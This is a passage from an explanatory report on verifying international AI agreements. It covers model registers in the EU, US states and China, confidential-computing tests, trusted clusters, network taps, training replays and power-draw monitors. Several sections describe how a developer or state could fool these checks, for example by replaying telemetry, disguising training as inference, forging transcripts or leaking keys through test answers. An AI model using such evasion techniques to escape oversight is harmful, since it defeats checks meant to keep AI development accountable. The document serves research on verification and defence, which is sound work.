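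Proposed compute thresholds have also moved with the frontier. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a moratorium above 10²⁴ FLOP and referred to a draft treaty by Miotti. A 2025 proposal that Miotti co-wrote set the ban a thousand times higher. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Bilge that uses a threshold differently, allowing development above 10²³ FLOP only in a joint international laboratory.

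For an inventory, the lower threshold matters more than the ban, because a register that started at the prohibited amount would list nothing until someone had already broken the rule. Each of the three proposals with two thresholds starts oversight at a hundredth of that amount, so a project can be noticed before it becomes a violation.

Koopmanschap and Barten also record limits on processing speed, in operations per second. Tarn's data centre can perform 10²⁰ operations a second at full speed, which is ten times the limit of Miotti and colleagues and equal to Aguirre's, if those limits apply to a whole data centre. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, Tarn would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the data centre would reach a speed limit long before the model reached a limit on total operations.

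High thresholds leave gaps. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. The revenue test would leave another serious gap in a treaty, because a government laboratory can train an enormous model with no revenue. The California State Assembly's analysis shows that legislators raised the revenue line from $100 million during negotiations and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the computing threshold. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year but can only recommend changes, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

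Outsiders disagree about how many models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025 that analysts estimated there were a few. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* put the number at zero and the threshold several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Both relied on estimates because developers seldom publish their totals. A declared figure for each model would settle the question only if somebody could check it.

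### What governments already receive

The European Union comes closest to having a register of models. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. If the Commission discovers a model it wasn't notified about, it may designate the model as posing systemic risk. Providers also keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, which the AI Office can request. The documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice suggests a secure hash as evidence of a model's authenticity.

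The public sees much less. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52*). But Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not comment when journalists asked in September 2026 which model versions were available in the EU.

The EU can check the information it receives. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require fixes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of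 systemic-risk models got additional questions.

It is less certain whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company. An article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), points out that the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The two-week notification rule can apply during training, which helps with a model intended for release, but the rule is a weaker basis for demanding details of a model the company never intends to sell.

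California does better on internal use, although it has no list of models. Under *SB 53*, large developers publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law keeps these summaries out of public records. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as relying on companies to disclose evidence and on government bodies to verify it. But the law doesn't require outside audits, because legislators dropped a plan for them to start in 2030.

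New York will soon have a register of large frontier developers. By 1 January 2027 each must file a statement with its names, addresses, principal owners and three contacts, and renew it every two years. The state will publish the list of developers, but the statements don't have to name any models. Developers describe their models in reports published on release, which cover languages, intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of risk assessments. Confidential summaries, normally produced every three months, cover internal use.

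The fine for a missing or false registration is $1,000 a day, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue. Other violations, such as a misleading safety statement, carry penalties of up to $1 million for a first offense. The state still has little capacity to look for violations. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time hire in September, and the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has added annual third-party audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

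China's system is based on services offered to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of the services and the companies behind them. The lists mix frontier models with minor ones because the system has no computing threshold. The security assessment largely covers prohibited content, personal data and discrimination. The measures do not cover models that a company or institute develops without offering them to the public in China.

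### Could the registers be joined?

If Tarn did business in all these places, merging their records would not reproduce its eight entries. The Brussels records might list two models, the assistant's family and the small model, while Albany's would list one company and Beijing's one service. The records would not show that the European model and the Chinese service used the same weights. The researchers' version might appear only in confidential summaries in California and New York, which describe risks but may not identify a file.

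CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that US states and foreign governments disagree on scope and key definitions. Confidentiality is another obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one among friendly governments. New York's office may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with "other governmental entities". *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that an existing platform for financial regulators could carry such reports between US states. Sending them to a rival power would be a separate political decision.

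Governments could keep their own thresholds and forms and add three common fields for each set of weights: the hash, the total training computation (including that of ancestor models), and the date. Two regulators could then discover that they were looking at the same model, or that a company had declared 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to one of them and 9 × 10²⁵ to the other. This would make it harder for companies to give different governments inconsistent accounts.

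That cross-check works best for models on sale in many countries. It would be weakest between the United States and China, because few American frontier services operate in mainland China and a Chinese developer can offer a model at home without filing it abroad. For a model that either government keeps to itself, a joint register would contain only what that government chose to enter.

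## How to inspect without learning the other side's secrets

A government will declare its most sensitive model only if the inspection that follows does not reveal the model's secrets. Political scientists call this problem the trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection thorough enough to prove that a state keeps its promise may also show a rival how to harm that state. For example, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Saddam Hussein's government obstructed UN weapons inspectors because it expected the United States to use what they saw to help overthrow it, rather than because it had weapons to hide. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but inspections never convinced the world that it had, which contributed to the war of 2003.

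### How much inspection a deal can bear

In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections must reveal enough that a state that cheated would expect to be caught, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned.

In the toy example from the first section, mutual restraint was worth 4, a race was worth 2, and cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of detection, *d*, passed one third. Suppose inspections also reveal secrets that would help the Verifier in a race, so that leaving the deal is worth 2 + *sd* to it, where *s* is the value of the secrets a perfect inspection would expose. The Verifier stays only while this is no more than 4, so *d* can be at most 2/*s*. If *s* is 3, any detection chance between one third and two thirds keeps both states in the deal. If *s* is 8, no level of inspection works, because the Verifier would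 leave at anything above one quarter and the Prover would cheat at anything below one third. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if inspections exposed no secrets, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

Many past agreements avoided the problem by covering only what each side could watch from outside. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have shown how weak its forces were, and France would not accept general limits without inspections. The great powers did limit their largest warships, because spies could follow the construction. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that could be monitored without inspectors. This approach works badly for AI, since satellites cannot show which model a data centre runs.

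The alternative is to lower *s*, which depends partly on what else is near the facility being inspected. Inspecting a company's data centre on an industrial estate reveals less than inspecting the same racks inside a military base, and Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment. Coe and Vaynman add that secretive states have more to lose from any visit. By that reasoning, Beijing would lose more from an inspection than Washington would, although American companies may have the more valuable models to steal. The rest of *s* depends on how much information leaves the building, which most technical proposals try to reduce.

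### What each side has to hide

Each state is both Prover and Verifier, so each has all of the following secrets to protect. In most cases, the other side needs much less information than a secret contains.

| Secret | What a rival could do with it | What the rival needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model without having trained it | The tested file has the declared hash |
| Algorithms and training code | Train better models with fewer chips | The declared code did the declared work |
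| Users' prompts and documents | Spy on people, companies and ministries | A sample of uses broke no rule |
| Locations of military chips | Attack them | The chips do only permitted work |
| Test questions | Train a model to pass them | The test measures what the treaty names |
| Intelligence sources | Find the informant or close the leak | Which site the inspectors want to see |

For military chips, Harack and colleagues suggest data centres built into shipping containers. Inspectors would check and seal a container, and the army could then move it to an undisclosed location.

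Intelligence sources are harder to protect, because asking to see a particular warehouse reveals to the Prover that some intelligence pointed to it. The two sides could use a secure computer to compare their records, such as Tarn's declaration of its electricity grid and the rival's estimates of it. But Harack and colleagues warn that the results might show Tarn how good the rival's intelligence is. The rival could also design its estimates so that the results revealed more about the grid than the treaty required.

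### A test that neither side can look into

Confidential computing uses features of a chip to let an agreed program work on secret data without showing the data to anyone, including the chip's owner. If Tarn's rival wanted to put its own secret virology questions to Tarn's assistant, the test could run like this:

1. Both sides read the program that will run the test, agree on it and record its hash.
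2. A chip loads the program into protected memory and produces an attestation. This is a statement of the program's hash, signed with a private key built into that chip.
3. Both sides check the signature and the hash. Tarn then sends its weights and the rival sends its questions, both encrypted so that only the attested program can read them.
4. The program confirms that the weights have the hash listed in the inventory, asks the questions and marks the answers.
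5. The program releases one signed line, containing the hashes of the model, the questions and the program, and the verdict: pass or fail. It then erases everything else.

The rival can test Tarn's model without seeing its weights or showing Tarn the questions. The hash of the questions also lets the rival show later that it used the same test on its own models.

Tarn still has to worry that the questions it cannot read might probe for its trade secrets instead of testing virology. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side could run automated checks on the other's hidden material and call in a human assessor if the checks raise an alarm. The assessor would report one bit per judgement. Because a person's memory cannot be wiped like a computer's, assessors might have to accept a ban of several years on working for any government or leading AI company.

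NVIDIA has offered confidential computing on its AI chips since the H100, and cooperating organisations have already tried evaluations of this kind. A test between rival states is much harder, because NVIDIA did not design the H100's protections to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and the party that owns the building can remove a chip and tamper with it. Harack and colleagues also cite work showing that someone who measures a chip's power use a thousand times a second can extract data from it even with the protections on.

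### Much may enter, very little may leave

A trusted cluster is a small set of computers that both parties have secured and use only for checks. It relies on walls and guards as well as on chip features, because a hidden flaw in a chip is much less useful to a thief if the chip cannot send a signal out of the room. Tarn's two-terabyte file and the rival's questions go in over a one-way link, an optical fibre with a laser at the outer end and only a light sensor at the inner end. Only a short verdict comes out, and the parties then wipe the machines.

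The parties have to agree on where to put this room. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral country, with both parties controlling what goes in and out. But if the agreement collapsed, the host could seize whatever was inside. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts the room inside the Prover's own data centre, so that secrets never leave the site, even in encrypted form. The Verifier then has to worry more about the Prover tampering with the machines. Cankaya thinks three server racks might be enough, which is small enough to guard much more strictly than a whole data centre. Neither version is available yet, and Baker and colleagues list building trusted clusters among the open research tasks.

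Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector may need to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but the warhead's radiation can reveal its design. An information barrier is a box of electronics between the radiation detector and the inspector. It compares the measurement with agreed values, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and shows only a green or a red light. The host country fears that the box secretly stores the measurement, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged the box to show green.

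Designers of information barriers have responded by using very simple electronics. Researchers at Princeton built a prototype around the 6502, a processor from 1975 with only a few thousand transistors. According to Cankaya, after three decades of such work, the only electronics that both sides could trust are extremely minimal chips. An AI test needs far more computing power than an information barrier, which compares a few measurements. Running a single copy of Tarn's assistant takes 32 H100-equivalents.

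Such equipment also takes time to develop. Harack and colleagues point out that work on the devices for checking missiles leaving a Soviet plant began years before the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

### How much a pass or a fail gives away

A pass-or-fail answer has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit, and 1,000 answers release at most 1,000 bits. A terabyte of weights is about 8 trillion bits, so a Verifier who received 1,000 answers a day would need about 22 million years to copy it, even if every answer revealed one bit of the weights. Predictable answers reveal less. If each answer has a 99% chance of being a pass, 1,000 of them carry only about 80 bits on average.

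The calculation shows that nobody can copy a whole model through the test's answers, but many valuable secrets are much smaller. An encryption key is often 256 bits long. If the rival had already stolen an encrypted copy of Tarn's weights, and the test program held the key to that copy, a rigged test could leak the key in 256 answers, giving the rival the whole model. Tarn can prevent this particular theft by encrypting the weights with a new key for every test.

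Facts about a model's design can take even less data to reveal. Ten bits, or ten yes-or-no answers, can pick out one of 1,024 options, which is enough to give the number of layers in a model. A single bit could matter if it revealed whether a ministry's model could give its users a way into the rival's power grid. The auditing room contains programmable machines that the Verifier controls and that work directly on weights and customers' data. Even a leak of a few bits from this room could have consequences, so Cankaya wants stricter protection for it than for the rest of the data centre.

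The calculation also counts only the official answers. If a rigged machine could send each answer at any of 1,000 distinguishable moments, the timing would add almost 10 bits per answer, so 1,000 answers and their timing could together leak about 11,000 bits. Releasing answers on a fixed schedule removes this channel. A machine could also leak information by failing on purpose, since a missing answer can serve as a signal. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on a tolerable fault rate and investigate if the machines exceed it. The parties also need to limit the number of tests, because small leaks add up.

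### Chips that neither side trusts

The main objection to these methods is that the equipment may be rigged. A Chinese inspector who relied on an NVIDIA chip's attestation would be trusting a key that an American company had installed. If the US government had a copy of the key, it could sign an attestation for a program that never ran. American inspectors would have the same worry about a Huawei chip.

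Inspectors cannot fully verify a chip by opening it. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. Inspectors also cannot prove that the next chip is identical to the one they destroyed. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers hid a flaw in a chip by changing only the distribution of the trace chemicals that give silicon its electrical properties. The change added no circuitry and was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

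Software and firmware add more weak points. Baker and colleagues expect that, until research makes substantial progress, states will probably be able to get around both the chips' own features and the devices attached to them. For now, it would be unwise for either government to let a secret model or a treaty depend on confidential computing alone.

**Hardware that both sides have vetted** can do simple jobs. Engineers can image chips with a single layer and large features, and the two sides could also make such chips together in an older factory. These chips are good enough for sensors or for comparing two numbers, but much too slow to run a frontier model. Cankaya proposes having a simple, trusted checker pass the heavy computation to a fast, untrusted machine while withholding the result the Prover has claimed. Without that result, a rigged machine cannot forge a match and has to do the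 computation correctly. The machine still handles secret data, so it has to stay inside the sealed room.

**Random sampling** can catch widespread tampering. If 1% of Tarn's 40,000 chips have been doctored and inspectors take apart 300 chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one doctored chip, assuming they recognise any they examine. If only four chips are doctored, the chance falls to about 3%. Sampling is useful against a cheat who has to alter many chips, for instance to disguise a large training run, but it offers little protection where a single doctored chip can leak a key.

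Cankaya's design, nicknamed "Glass Perimeter" in 2026, uses **independent machines that check each other** and needs no chip that both sides trust. Both sides watch the building, and every data line that crosses its boundary runs through a network tap, which the Verifier relies on. The tap hashes the traffic and sends out only the hashes. Its output passes through an optical splitter, little more than two glass fibres fused together, which gives Tarn an exact copy. Tarn can then recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.

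The timing or colour of the tap's light might still carry a hidden message. Tarn therefore receives the signal on its own device and retransmits it as new light, at times the tap cannot control. Another splitter returns a copy of this new signal to the tap, which checks that Tarn has not altered the hashes. Each side uses electronics it trusts to check the other's, and both can inspect the glass under a microscope.

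Later the Verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and Tarn sends the matching data to the sealed room. There, separate computers, each trusted by one of Tarn, the rival and a third party, check the data, partly by re-running the work. A verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree. Tarn would therefore have to corrupt the rival's computer to get a false pass, and the rival would have to get data past Tarn's computer to steal it.

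The parts are fairly ordinary, and the German stock exchange already uses comparable taps to record trading traffic. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on the lines between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to its cost. Guarding the perimeter may be harder, because one unnoticed transmitter would defeat the taps and transmitters keep getting smaller. When two machines give different results, it may be unclear whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The parties would need an agreed way to investigate, or a run of innocent faults could wreck the treaty. Cankaya published the design as a working draft to invite criticism, and engineers have not yet built the complete system and let skilled attackers try to break it.

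Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, all layers that Baker and colleagues recommend, do not depend on chips. A hidden flaw that defeated every attestation in Tarn's data centre would not stop an engineer from reporting what the company was doing. The technical layers are less independent of each other than they look. Network taps and power sensors may both send their data to the same trusted cluster, so anyone who corrupted that cluster could defeat both.

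How secure inspection systems need to be also depends on how well the secrets are protected today. Harack and colleagues report that few institutions, if any, can withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states. If a rival's spies can already reach Tarn's weights, a well-built inspection system may add little danger. The added danger grows as laboratories improve their defences, because inspection could then give spies access they would otherwise lack.

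A state that wants to keep the treaty has a reason not to abuse its inspections. If it were caught even once trying to steal secrets through the inspection equipment, it could lose its access to the other side's data centres, whereas an ordinary hacker can fail repeatedly and keep trying. The protections therefore don't have to be perfect, as long as each side thinks that an attempt would probably be noticed and that it would lose more than the secret is worth.

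## Matching declared systems to the work done in known data centres

Tarn declares that its data centre spent 100 days training the base model and has been used to answer customers' questions ever since. Both sides can safely test this claim in a sealed room, but the Verifier still needs evidence to bring into it. The Verifier has to establish that the declared data and code really produced the declared weights (1.A), and that the same chips had no time left for another large training run (2.A). The second task depends on the first, because the Verifier has to know how much chip time the declared work took before it can work out how much was left over.

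### Replaying pieces of a training run

The most direct check would be to repeat the whole run and compare the final weights. That would occupy another 100,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, and the weights still wouldn't match exactly. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed replaying only small pieces, which the Verifier picks at random. For Tarn, the scheme would work like this:

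1. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days for each chip, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the work and copies the part of the model's weights in that chip's memory. It stores a hash of this snapshot where Tarn cannot change it. If the moments were predictable, Tarn could load harmless weights just beforehand.
2. Tarn keeps a transcript of the run: the training data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints. The Verifier receives only hashes of these.
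3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For each one, Tarn has to produce the transcript of the run that the snapshot came from.
4. In a trusted cluster, the Verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. It loads the earlier one, trains it on the recorded data and compares the result with the later one. The segment passes if the difference is within an agreed tolerance.
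5. Programs in the same cluster then check the transcript against the treaty, for instance by adding up the FLOP.

Choosing segments at random keeps the number of replays low. Tarn's 600 checkpoints divide its run into 600 segments. If 30 of those segments do not reproduce, 60 random replays have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

The replays still require a lot of compute. Each segment is four hours' work for the whole data centre, or 400,000 H100-hours, and a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would need almost 17 days to repeat it. Sixty segments would take nearly three years. If Tarn also saved pairs of checkpoints one minute apart, at moments it could not predict, the cluster could replay each pair in about 100 minutes. The extra checkpoints would need more storage, since each one takes up terabytes.

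Inspectors would need to examine relatively few chips to find a very large training run. Shavit calculated how many H100s out of 100,000 they would have to examine each year for a 90% chance of catching a chip that took part. They would need to examine 60 for a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because it would occupy about 4% of the chips even if its owner spread it over a year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would require about 770 inspections, and one the size of GPT-3's, OpenAI's 2020 model, about 24,000. These figures strictly apply to runs of twice the stated size, since a snapshot from the first half of such a run would show a model still under the limit.

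One of the scheme's two weak points is the firmware. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that monitoring firmware that can prove its own integrity against a hostile operator does not yet exist.

Tarn might also construct a false transcript that leads to the right snapshot but misstates the data. Shavit built on proof of learning, an earlier method that lets developers show they trained a model themselves, and other researchers have found ways to fool that method. A state would be an even harder opponent, since it knows the true transcript and might use more computing power on the forgery than on the original run. Baker and colleagues still list detecting such forgeries among the open research problems.

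Shavit suggests that Tarn could commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it cannot know which weights the snapshots will capture. Shavit also suggests requiring Tarn to derive the model's random starting weights from a short published number, which would stop it from presenting a half-trained model as a new one. But committing to the data in advance does not fit reinforcement learning well, because the model produces much of its own training data during training.

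### Why honest runs give different results

Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, because it rounds down after each addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip adds up enormous numbers of products, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling.

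In training, these differences grow with every step, which is another reason to replay short segments. They also make the tolerance hard to set, because inspectors will accuse an honest developer if it is too tight, and a dishonest one could make changes undetected if it is too loose.

The Verifier also has to check inference, the running of a finished model, because Tarn will say its chips spent much of their time answering customers. A rounding difference during inference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through the same model produced 80 different answers, even though the software always took the most likely next word.

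Their own method makes such answers checkable. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. The software usually adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total, so that answers vary. If Tarn and the Verifier generate the noise from the same seed (starting number), both should pick the same token.

The Verifier feeds Tarn's prompt and answer through the model in one pass, rather than generating a new answer, and works out which token the model would have picked at each position given the text so far. Because each pick is based on Tarn's text, one disagreement doesn't affect the comparison of later tokens. Reading a finished answer is three to five times as fast as generating it, so rechecking 1% of Tarn's answers would take about 0.2% to 0.3% of the computing used to generate all of them.

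Suppose that at one position the totals are 5.3 for "enzyme", 5.2 for "protein" and −3 for "banana". If Tarn's answer has "enzyme" there, the mismatch is zero. If it has "protein", the mismatch is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If it has "banana", the mismatch is 8.3, which would need another explanation. The Verifier averages the mismatches over many tokens and compares the average with the range it has measured on honest machines.

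Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, their test could distinguish the proper model almost perfectly from a copy compressed to four bits per weight. Differences between honest runs were larger when the two sides used different types of chip, and this hid one small change of settings in the larger of two models they tested. A treaty could partly avoid this problem by requiring the trusted cluster to use the same chips and software as the data centre. On fixed hardware, software that always adds numbers in the same order can remove most of the variation, and the Verifier could then require an exact match.

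Zero-knowledge proofs would be stronger in principle, but they are far too slow for now. With them, Tarn could prove mathematically that it ran the declared model, without revealing the weights and without anyone having to repeat the work. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove one answer of 2,000 tokens from a model with 13 billion weights, plus 23 days of preparation.

Companies have their own reasons to want this kind of check, since it can expose software faults and insider tampering. According to FAR.AI's page for the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs to tie them to one set of weights.

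### Evidence from chips, cables and power lines

Replays test only what Tarn has declared. To learn what else the chips did, the Verifier needs records that Tarn did not write. Baker and colleagues compare three sources of such records, and the table adds experience from 2026.

| Source | What it records | What it costs | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the chip | Programs and weights in memory | Little on new chips; insecure older ones may need replacing | Basic security features are on sale, but none that a hostile state could not defeat |
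| Network taps | Data passing between chips, servers or buildings | Little on a building's outside lines; more on the many lines inside | Designs, components and a one-rack pilot |
| Power and other analog sensors | Physical traces of activity, such as current, but not its content | Probes, tamper-proof enclosures and access to the site | Experiments on single chips |

Chip features could give the most detailed evidence, but the Verifier has to trust the chip's readings. AI chips already report their power use, temperature and clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used such readings to recognise training. Their data covered 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference workloads and 19 of other kinds. The classifier averaged about 98% accuracy across twenty types of disguise, but caught only about 43%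 of cases of the hardest type. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that the operator's own software collects these readings, so the operator could replay readings from permitted work, a problem that no improvement to the classifier would solve.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) tested whether the time a chip takes over calculations and memory requests can reveal how busy it is, even when the chip and its host computer may both be compromised. The timings shifted with other activity, and Saleh K. presents them as a complement to other evidence.

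Network taps capture the inputs and outputs that a replay needs, and hashes of that data stop Tarn from substituting a false version later. Cankaya notes that engineers can add taps to any existing data centre, either on its outside lines or at several levels within it. Taps on the outside lines reveal little about a training run that stays in the building. Taps between the chips would record the updates that chips exchange during training, but Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. They also say that showing from this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work is an unsolved problem.

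*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya thinks political and commercial acceptance of a complete system will depend on keeping its cost below 10%, and ideally below 1%, of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

A tap cannot record a calculation that sends no data through it, so the Verifier also has to check whether the declared work was enough to keep the chips busy.

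### Adding up the work

Compute accounting means checking that the declared work adds up to all the work the known chips could have done. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If the Verifier can match this total to Tarn's declarations only to within 5%, about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP remain unexplained, which is more than the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Tarn may have done nothing wrong, since chips fail, restart and wait for work. But the gap is large enough to hide an undeclared run of that size, and the Verifier cannot tell from the total alone whether there was one.

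A percentage error that is acceptable at a small site can be far too large at a big one. The next table shows the largest error that would keep the gap over 90 days smaller than a run of a given size.

| Size of undeclared run to rule out | 100,000 H100s | 1,000,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32% | 3% |

The parties would have to halve these figures to guard against runs that Tarn splits between two hiding places. Compute accounting at a site like Tarn's could plausibly rule out a second frontier model trained from scratch. It is much less able to rule out a smaller model or further training of an existing one. Further training can change a model's behaviour using a small fraction of the original computing.

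The 40% is itself an estimate. If Tarn's engineers can get 42% out of the chips, the total is 5% higher, which accounts for the whole gap of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP even if the declarations contain no errors. At 50%, the Verifier would have overlooked 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Replays help here too, because the Verifier can time the declared work on identical chips to learn how long it should have taken. Baker and colleagues treat estimating the best achievable speed as another open problem.

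A power meter offers a separate estimate of the total, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson and colleagues worked out how much hidden computing a perfect meter would fail to exclude if the operator tried to deceive it. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Leaving aside cooling and other overheads, the energy budget limits hidden work, as a share of the machine's full capacity, to

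*u* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*ₕ.

Here *u* is the share of capacity the declared work uses, *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and *r*ₕ is the lowest possible energy per hidden operation. Hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

Suppose, using invented values, that the declared work takes up 40% of capacity and uses between 0.8 and 1.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, while hidden work can use as little as 0.5. Hidden work could then take up to 0.4 × (1.2 − 0.8) / 0.5, or 32%, of capacity without being detectable from the meter readings. If the Verifier re-ran the declared work and narrowed the range to between 0.98 and 1.02 picojoules, that share would fall to about 3%.

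The measured results, from NVIDIA's older A100 chips, are less favourable. In the worst case the limit was 116% of declared capacity, which is possible because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a schedule that hid at least 41% without raising the energy total. When the Verifier had the most help, including the right to re-run declared work under observed conditions, the limit fell to 5.9%. Tarn's full capacity over 90 days is 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. If the same ratio applied to its chips, up to 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations could still go undetected by the meter.

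Monitoring for longer does not solve this, because it averages out random measurement errors but not the uncertainty that the operator controls. A 5% gap that persisted for a year would add up to 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Verifier can improve its checks by considering what form hidden work would take. A gap of 5% might mean that 5,000 chips did hidden work for the whole 90 days, or that all 100,000 did it for four and a half days. In the first case, inspecting 60 random chips would give a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 5,000, though the inspectors would still need a trustworthy log to recognise it. In the second case, activity across the whole building would change for days, and sensors might detect this from the pattern of the current even if the energy total looked normal.

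### Recognising training by its current

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models excluded from its training data. Training is most distinctive when the chip updates the weights, because memory speed limits this step and the current dips briefly.

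They then disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of the disguises, a detector trained on examples of the other kinds still caught at least 99% of cases. For the fourth, it caught 48% to 88%, depending on the model, and an extra rule for detecting the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a cheat would need more chips or more time, which other checks might detect.

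A classifier of this kind may fail on a disguise that nobody has thought of. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead trained a monitor only on the declared work and had it raise an alarm at anything else. Kimpson hid training episodes inside ordinary inference on a single H200, and the monitor detected all 188 scored episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

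The monitor's accuracy depends on the recordings it learns from. When Kimpson left the idle state out of them, the monitor raised an alarm almost the whole time the chip was idle. That failure is obvious and easy to correct. But when the recordings contained some training, the monitor missed later training. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and then test the monitor with training they know about. The test cases have to resemble disguised training, because in one experiment the faulty monitor still caught undisguised training. The recordings should also span several days, because a monitor that learned from a few minutes on one day flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

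These results come from one chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than Tarn's. If Tarn had a monitor on each of its 40,000 chips and each gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 4,500 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine signals from many chips before investigating. Even a real alarm would show only that a chip was not doing its declared work, and it could as easily be running a climate model as training an AI system in secret.

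### Data centres that may only run models

The parties could also make training impractical in some data centres instead of trying to recognise it. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large updates, whereas a finished model mostly sends and receives text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within groups and slow ones between them. A connection limited to one megabyte a second would carry a 1,000-word answer in about a hundredth of a second, but would take 23 days to carry a two-terabyte file.

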